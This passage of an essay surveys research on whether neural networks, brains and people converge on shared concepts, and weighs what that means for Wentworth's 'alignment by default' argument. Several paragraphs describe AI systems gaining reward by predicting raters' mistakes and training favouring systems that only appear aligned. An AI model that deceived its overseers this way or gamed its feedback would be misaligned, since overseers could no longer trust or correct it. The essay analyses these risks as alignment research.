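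The averages measure how much networks agree at each depth, and the correlations measure whether the dimensions they agree on are the semantic ones, so the opposite trends in the two columns don't conflict. Networks agree most in their early layers, but people labeled only 3% of the dimensions there as purely semantic and 14% as a mixture of semantic and visual. In later layers, networks agree less overall, but the dimensions they agree on are increasingly about objects and concepts.

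A low average leaves room for a few widely shared dimensions. In an invented case, if 10 of a network's 50 dimensions scored 0.40 and the other 40 scored 0.145, the average would be 0.196. The falling averages fit the fading agreement of channel weights that Guth and Ménard found in deeper layers. (The averages are only roughly comparable, because the networks' dimensions at each depth form a different reference set.)

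Critics are therefore right that networks grow less alike toward the output, but concepts make up much of the agreement that remains, as defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis claim. This agreement does not cover most of what a network represents, though. On average, removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarities between photographs no more than removing a dimension specific to that network. Dimensions that people could not interpret contributed just as much to how the networks organized photographs.

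### Links to brains and human judgments

The hypothesis is about many kinds of mind, so agreement between networks matters more if it extends to animals and people. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared fMRI recordings of human brain activity with hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks that differed in design, task and training data. The dimensions that best matched the brain were those that many networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain.

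Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reasonably count this result among their strongest evidence. The networks resembled brains mostly in the dimensions that different network designs had in common. If the resemblance existed only because engineers had copied parts of the visual system, it might have been concentrated in networks with particular designs. Some of the shared dimensions in later layers also seemed to represent high-level properties, which edge filters do not.

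But a few dimensions can dominate a similarity score without covering many concepts. In CKA, for example, each independent dimension counts in proportion to the square of its variance. Suppose a layer has one broad dimension, such as animals against artifacts, with a variance of 10, and 20 finer ones with a variance of 1 each. A copy that kept only the broad dimension would still have a CKA of 100/(10 × √120), or 0.91, with the full layer. Networks and brains might share the broadest divisions between objects and still differ on narrower concepts such as "tree".

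Mahner and colleagues found similar links in monkeys and people. They used the networks to predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques that had seen the same photographs. Networks with more universal dimensions gave better predictions, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. The correlation was 0.91 in the slightly earlier layers that the table above calls late.

The comparison with people used about 4.6 million judgments in which someone saw three objects and chose the odd one out. Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted these choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of the choices on average and the other half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

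Agreement about object categories doesn't fully explain these links. After adjusting for how well each network's dimensions separated the 1,854 kinds of object, the correlation with human choices was 0.58, and the correlation with monkey activity hardly changed. Training networks further to match human similarity judgments also tended to make them more like other networks. Of nine networks that other researchers had trained this way, eight became more universal, and the average universality of all nine rose from 0.203 to 0.258.

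But the link with human choices is weaker evidence of learned concepts than the link with the monkeys, because it also appears in untrained networks. Among those networks, universality had a correlation of 0.67 with how well a network matched human choices, although they matched these choices only slightly better than chance. The corresponding correlation for the monkeys was just 0.06.

The choice of models and photographs also limits these results. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects. People had also sorted those photographs by kind of object, which favors dimensions that follow human categories. With ObjectNet photographs, which show objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles, the ranking of networks by universality stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81. But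 ObjectNet also shows familiar objects, and neither collection includes inputs such as adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network.

It is also unknown whether networks agree on finer distinctions within a category. When Mahner and colleagues looked at only the 12 photographs of a single kind of object, agreement was about the same as for shuffled photographs, but they think 12 are too few to tell. Their method also cannot recover concepts that a network represents at several levels of abstraction, so some agreement may be hidden among the dimensions that seem specific to one network.

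### How much the training task matters

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single feature of a network's design or training explains universality. Universality was not reliably related to a network's size or its ImageNet accuracy, and convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly in it. Networks trained on unlabeled photographs also had universal dimensions, so this agreement does not require category labels.

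Several of these comparisons included only 9 to 12 networks each, however, so they could have missed moderate effects. The training task made a clear difference when Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, such as recognizing objects, estimating depth and removing noise. Networks trained on semantic tasks had the most universal dimensions, and the network trained to remove noise had the least universal ones. All the groups had average scores between 0.05 and 0.12, well below the median of the full collection. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrow range of the training.

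This is evidence against the strongest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the environment determines a system's concepts almost regardless of its goals. A defender could reply that removing noise from small details requires little general knowledge, so such a network does not need most natural abstractions.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, provide some support for that reply. They examined which photographs four large networks placed close together at each depth. Layers at similar depths usually matched best across networks, but the late layers differed with the training task. Two networks trained to classify photographs lost much of their sensitivity to color, texture and edge density, while DINOv2, which learns without labels, kept it.

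The fourth network, iGPT, learned only to predict the next pixel of an image, but its middle layers grouped photographs partly by meaning. For a photograph of a dog, the nearest neighbors in the middle layer were four-legged mammals, often dogs. This grouping disappeared in the late layers, which makes sense for a network that outputs a pixel. Predicting small details can therefore lead a network to group images by concept, but comparing only final layers would not show this.

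### Language models agree less near the output

Usama and Chang tested whether language models that represent a problem similarly also solve it similarly. They gave 14 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would answer correctly. They called the first layer where the classifier did better than chance, and every layer after it, "post-decision", and the earlier layers "pre-decision".

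The average CKA between models was 0.875 before the decision stage and 0.274 after it. In 89 of the 91 pairs of models, the score fell by more than 0.40. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but produce answers in different ways. They compare the models to mammal species, which share visual edge detectors but have very different systems for planning and movement.

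These are raw scores, so the 0.875 may be inflated. With 800 problems and 3,200 units that all vary equally and independently, unrelated layers would score about 0.80. Real layers vary mainly along fewer directions, which should lower the chance level, but nobody can tell how much of the 0.875 is meaningful without calculating that level. Inflation is less likely to explain the drop, because the problems stay the same and the layers of a language model usually have the same width. The size of the drop is still uncertain, because in a separate analysis Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

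The drop also doesn't show that the models have different concepts. The last layers of a language model prepare its next word or part of a word, and the models split text differently. They could share a concept of a tree in their middle layers and still differ in how they turn it into output, much as iGPT's grouping of dogs disappears before it predicts a pixel.

More surprisingly, untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained ones were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Inflated CKA scores probably don't explain this, because the overlap between nearest neighbors, which would be below 0.01 by chance, was also higher before training (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang infer that the models' shared design makes them similar from the start and that learning drives them apart.

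Testing that inference requires comparing untrained networks with trained ones, as Mahner and colleagues did for vision models. Their untrained networks also agreed with one another, but hardly at all with trained networks, so training had replaced one kind of agreement with another. If the same holds for language models, most of the 0.612 could be learned even though total agreement fell. If untrained and trained language models turned out to be very similar, the 0.612 would mostly reflect their shared design.

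Usama and Chang also found more agreement on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This is harder to explain if models converge because they are all approaching an accurate picture of the world. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. This explanation fits the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins, but Usama and Chang proposed it only after seeing the result.

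### What edge filters could not have shown

No study of first-layer filters could have revealed a shared dimension for food. Researchers have to measure shared concepts directly, by finding the dimensions that represent them and checking whether those dimensions recur across networks more than they would by chance or in untrained networks.

The measurement could have given evidence against shared object concepts if the most universal dimensions in late layers had been about color or texture and the object dimensions had varied from one network to the next. An earlier study by Mahner and other colleagues had found mainly visual dimensions in a small set of networks. The efficient coding calculations of the 1990s did not predict the result either.

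Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this result had a probability of 0.8 if different minds form the same high-level concepts and 0.4 if they don't. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which would raise the probability of shared concepts from 0.50 to 0.67. In the earlier calculation, the edge filters raised it only to 0.51. A figure much lower than 0.4 would be hard to justify, because people chose the photographs, the object categories and most of the training tasks, and those choices could make networks agree on human concepts even if other kinds of mind would not.

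## Is the agreement found so far the kind that alignment arguments need?

Alignment arguments need more agreement than researchers have measured so far. Networks share some semantic dimensions, such as those for food and plants. A system that pursued human values would need a concept of them that stayed correct in unusual cases and while the system was trying hard to satisfy it. In image networks, agreement with people often breaks down under such conditions, though better training restores some of it.

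### The two steps of alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* describes how ordinary training might produce an aligned system. A network learns to predict a lot of data about the world and forms a simple internal representation of human values along the way. Designers then give a second system access to this network and train it on feedback about what people want. They hope the second system learns to use the representation as its goal.

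Feedback is never a perfect record of what people want. If raters reward answers that only look right, a system can earn the most reward by predicting the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes that a system that already has a concept of human values would use it instead, because that is easier than modeling the raters. For this to work, the feedback would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced it. Wentworth warns that there may be no feedback that meets both requirements.

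The essay gives the first step a probability of about 70%, and the second 10 to 20% if the first succeeds. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14%, consistent with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10%. Wentworth most expects failure through deception, where training favors a system that appears to do what people want over one that does it. The long-run estimate is perhaps half as high, because the first aligned system would also have to align its successors. A later essay, *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* (2023), raises the overall figure to around 30%.

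The meaning of the 70% is disputed. The essay applies it to a simple representation of human values. In a comment below the essay, Wentworth says that almost every reader missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, such as trees, cars and other people. Wentworth is confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. Wentworth later said that the 70% was for the inputs, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and raised it to at least 85%. On that reading, there is no estimate for a simple representation of values, which is the part of the argument that matters most.

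### What a shared dimension leaves open

Suppose that two networks both have a dimension with high values for photographs of animals. To serve as a system's goal, a concept would have to meet several further conditions:

- It must be abstract enough. A photograph can show food or an animal, but it seldom shows whether someone consented to something.
- It must be precise at its boundary. Two dimensions can agree closely on average and still put difficult cases on opposite sides.
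- It must be stable under optimization, meaning that it still matches the human concept when a system searches for whatever scores highest on it.
- Training must select it over close rivals, such as what people say they value.

A few examples are sometimes enough to convey which concept someone means. In a case from the comments on *Alignment By Default*, someone who doesn't speak your language points to two power outlets in turn. You would assume they mean power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both fit. Wentworth's second step relies on a trained system making the same kind of guess about values.

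But what people value and what they say they value are both natural ways to interpret the feedback. Suppose they differ in one case in 100. Ten random examples would then have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including such a case, and 100 examples would have about a 63% chance. If the labels record what people say, each of these cases favors the wrong concept, so collecting more examples makes the problem worse.

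The same commenter points out that "human values" is ambiguous. It could mean the values an ideal philosopher would hold after long reflection, but the commenter doubts that anyone could recognize these from ten examples. It could also mean whatever people use the phrase to mean. A system could learn that from text whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but everyday talk about values is contradictory and full of displays of virtue. So the easiest concept to find may be a bad one to pursue.

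### Agreement under optimization

Adversarial examples test whether a network's concepts are stable. Someone slightly adjusts the pixels in a photograph of an apple to maximize the network's response for "toaster". The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network now confidently labels it a toaster.

A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes a weighted sum of the roughly 150,000 pixel values in a 224 × 224 color image, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.004 is too small to notice. If each pixel value moves up or down by 0.004 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the response typically moves by about 0.015. If each instead moves by 0.004 in the direction that raises the response, the response rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Ordinary noise would therefore almost never reveal a weakness that a deliberate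 search finds immediately.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, uses adversarial examples to argue that agreement between networks and people can be superficial. A network's concept of an apple matches the human one on natural photographs but quickly departs from it under optimization. This happens even when the goal is only to find the most apple-like image, with no attempt to fool the network. That case is closer to the worry about alignment, since a system that pursues a goal also looks for whatever satisfies it best.

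The essay also describes a partial remedy from Fort and a colleague, who trained networks on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. According to the essay, attacks on these networks changed images in ways that people could understand. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark contour and reusing the white pixels as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. On the limited evidence of this one line of work, the essay infers that networks can learn human-like concepts of mountains and elephants from internet images, but only if their design includes a constraint of this kind.

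An adversarial example shows that a network distinguishes between images that look the same to people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) tests for the opposite error, where a network treats things as the same that people perceive as different. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces the same activity in one stage of a network as a natural one does. People often could not recognize metamers that matched the activity of late stages.

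Metamers that were hard for people to recognize tended to be hard for other networks too. So each network seems to ignore some differences that affect other networks and that the task doesn't require it to ignore. This is evidence against full agreement between networks, as well as between networks and people. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier to recognize but did not close the gap. Networks that did well on standard comparisons with brain data did not always have recognizable metamers, so the links between shared dimensions and brain activity cannot replace this test.

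Early layers can also differ from human vision. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered photographs along directions taken from an early, a middle and a late layer of a network. Participants briefly saw the original and the altered version, then said which of the two a third image matched. They were less sensitive to changes based on early features than to those based on high-level features. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matched human vision less well at the low level. They tested only one network, and used texture-like summaries of its activity, which discard position. Still, two systems can both have edge filters and differ in which low-level changes they detect.

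### Shape and texture

A concept can also fail on images that nobody has optimized. A network whose concept of a dog was a concept of dog fur would agree with people about most photographs of dogs but disagree about a bronze statue of one. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that people go by shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 go by texture in 70 to 80% of trials.

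That test probably exaggerated the difference. The misleading texture covered the background as well as the object, and in *Visual Anagrams*, removing it from the background raised shape scores substantially across 86 networks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

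Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt local shape, they cut each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. To suppress texture, they smoothed away fine detail but kept most of the edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks retained:

| Viewer | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
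|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with text | 76% | 95% |

The network with basic training depended mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled its accuracy on shuffled images without changing its design, and CLIP came closest to people overall. These results favor defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis, who expect better-trained systems to have more human-like concepts. But CLIP and people could each keep 76% of their accuracy while making mistakes on different photographs. Some modern training methods also resemble the shuffling, so they may prepare a network specifically for this test.

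Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling and smoothing may destroy different amounts of useful information. They describe each image by a fixed set of simple features and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then:

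1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

For instance, if J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. When Jiang and colleagues compared alterations that did similar damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from shape distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape after all.

The matching may not be the only reason for the different conclusion. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image. At the settings they chose for a first comparison, before matching, blurring already hurt four of the five networks more than warping did. The cue these networks appear to rely on most therefore depends partly on how researchers remove each cue. Both studies find large differences between networks, and Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally coped better than convolutional networks. Photographs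 of dogs alone evidently do not determine which cues a network uses to recognize a dog.

### Shared environments and shared training

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains such results by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. But that body shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water and look very different. On this view, systems form the same concept when they have similar data, resource constraints and designs, and may stop agreeing when one of these changes.

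Some of the relevant conditions are nearly universal. Any physical system spends energy to compute, so it benefits from compressing what it knows. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would have concepts of objects, causes and arithmetic. It predicts more agreement about chairs, money and promises if the aliens study Earth or learn from human data, as today's networks do.

Agreement between similar systems fits this view and the stronger natural abstraction hypothesis equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A commenter who defends the natural abstraction hypothesis replies that it assumes only two pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that nearly all learners share both. To test that reply, researchers would need to compare systems that share those two pressures and little else. The networks in the previous section also learned from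 photographs taken by people, and many had similar training tasks.

The distinction matters most for moral concepts. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, learned a fairly general concept of good. Relying on that concept may be reasonably safe if it is a natural abstraction. But if it matches the human concept only under conditions like those in training, a system that optimizes hard for it could end up in situations where the two differ. The essay leaves open which is true, but warns that both possibilities can look the same until someone relies on the concept.

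### Broader training and human judgments

Defenders can blame a network's strange features on narrow training. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, provide evidence on whether broader training removes them and whether training on human judgments does. They asked people and networks to pick the odd one out of three images. Some questions compared broadly different categories, some asked for fine distinctions within one category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. A network's score is how often it agreed with the majority of people:

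| Type of question | Networks before extra training | Networks after training on human judgments | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. The networks were initially good at boundaries between categories and surprisingly poor at broad categories. One of them represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background. Mahner and colleagues found that many networks share broad semantic dimensions, but a network with such dimensions can still organize many images in ways people would not.

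For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large vision model to imitate human choices about everyday objects. They used this model to judge a huge number of image triplets from ImageNet, then trained other networks to reproduce its judgments. The lizards moved closer to other animals in the networks' representations. Networks that had learned from different tasks also became much more similar to one another, so in this case the agreement came from a shared source of human judgments.

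Broader training helped less. Two Gemini models, trained on text as well as images, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better, but much worse than the networks trained on human judgments. Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of natural images meant to reflect the human environment more closely, did badly. These results suggest that narrow training isn't the whole problem, but the evidence is limited because the Gemini models were versions 2.0 and 2.5, and more capable models may do better.

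Learning the human categories also made the networks more useful. When they had only one labeled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Such gains would be surprising if human categories were arbitrary. But people also chose the categories in these tests, which gives human-like networks an advantage. ImageNet-A also doesn't show whether the new concepts are stable under optimization, because nobody altered its photographs to fool a network.

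Networks can therefore learn human concepts that they did not form by default, if people provide the right examples. This works well for objects, because people's judgments about whether a lizard is more like a dog or a fern are a good guide to their concept of an animal. But a teacher model that imitates human judgments about values would again learn what people say, including their mistakes and their attempts to appear virtuous.

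### Unique and useful abstractions

In the stronger version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, people and AI systems converge on a unique set of abstractions. In the weaker version, useful abstractions are few enough that designers who search a system widely have a good chance of finding one that matches their own. The plan could then still work even if a network had many strange features, provided that the network also had the human concept and the designers could find it.

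The weaker version could help alignment even if human values are not natural abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* notes that systems would still have simple representations of many human concepts, which would make interpretability research more likely to succeed. A system also need not have every useful concept from the start. A person who has never seen snow learns the concept quickly from a few examples, and if the hypothesis is right, AI systems with general abilities should do the same.

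However, a system that can learn a concept may not use it. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of the dance that honeybees use to tell one another where flowers are. People can understand the dance, but only after researchers spent years studying it, and most people have no use for the concept. The reply in the comments is that natural abstractions take far fewer resources to use than the alternatives, so capable systems will have a reason to adopt them. This is plausible for trees and people, which affect many things a system might need to predict or control. It is less clear that a system would need an accurate concept of what people value when a rough model of their behavior would be enough.

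Finding the concept could also be difficult. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates this with a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled data still contains all the original information. A network could likewise contain complete information about human values in a form its designers could not read. *Natural Abstractions* adds that no theorem had yet shown that natural abstractions form the discrete set the hypothesis needs, so a search may turn up many similar concepts with no clear way to choose among them.

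Edge filters fit the weaker version better than the stronger one, because networks share a type of filter rather than an exact set of filters. Edge filters are also easy to find, but researchers already knew what they look like. Nobody knows what a representation of human values would look like. Wentworth writes in *Alignment By Default* that researchers don't even know what type of thing to look for, and might not recognize it if they saw it.

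Small differences between edge filters also do little harm, because the rest of a network can adjust to them during training, as it did to Lindeberg and colleagues' idealized filters. But if a system adopts a slightly wrong concept of human values as its goal, the rest of the system will adjust to pursue that concept, and only people who notice the error can correct it.
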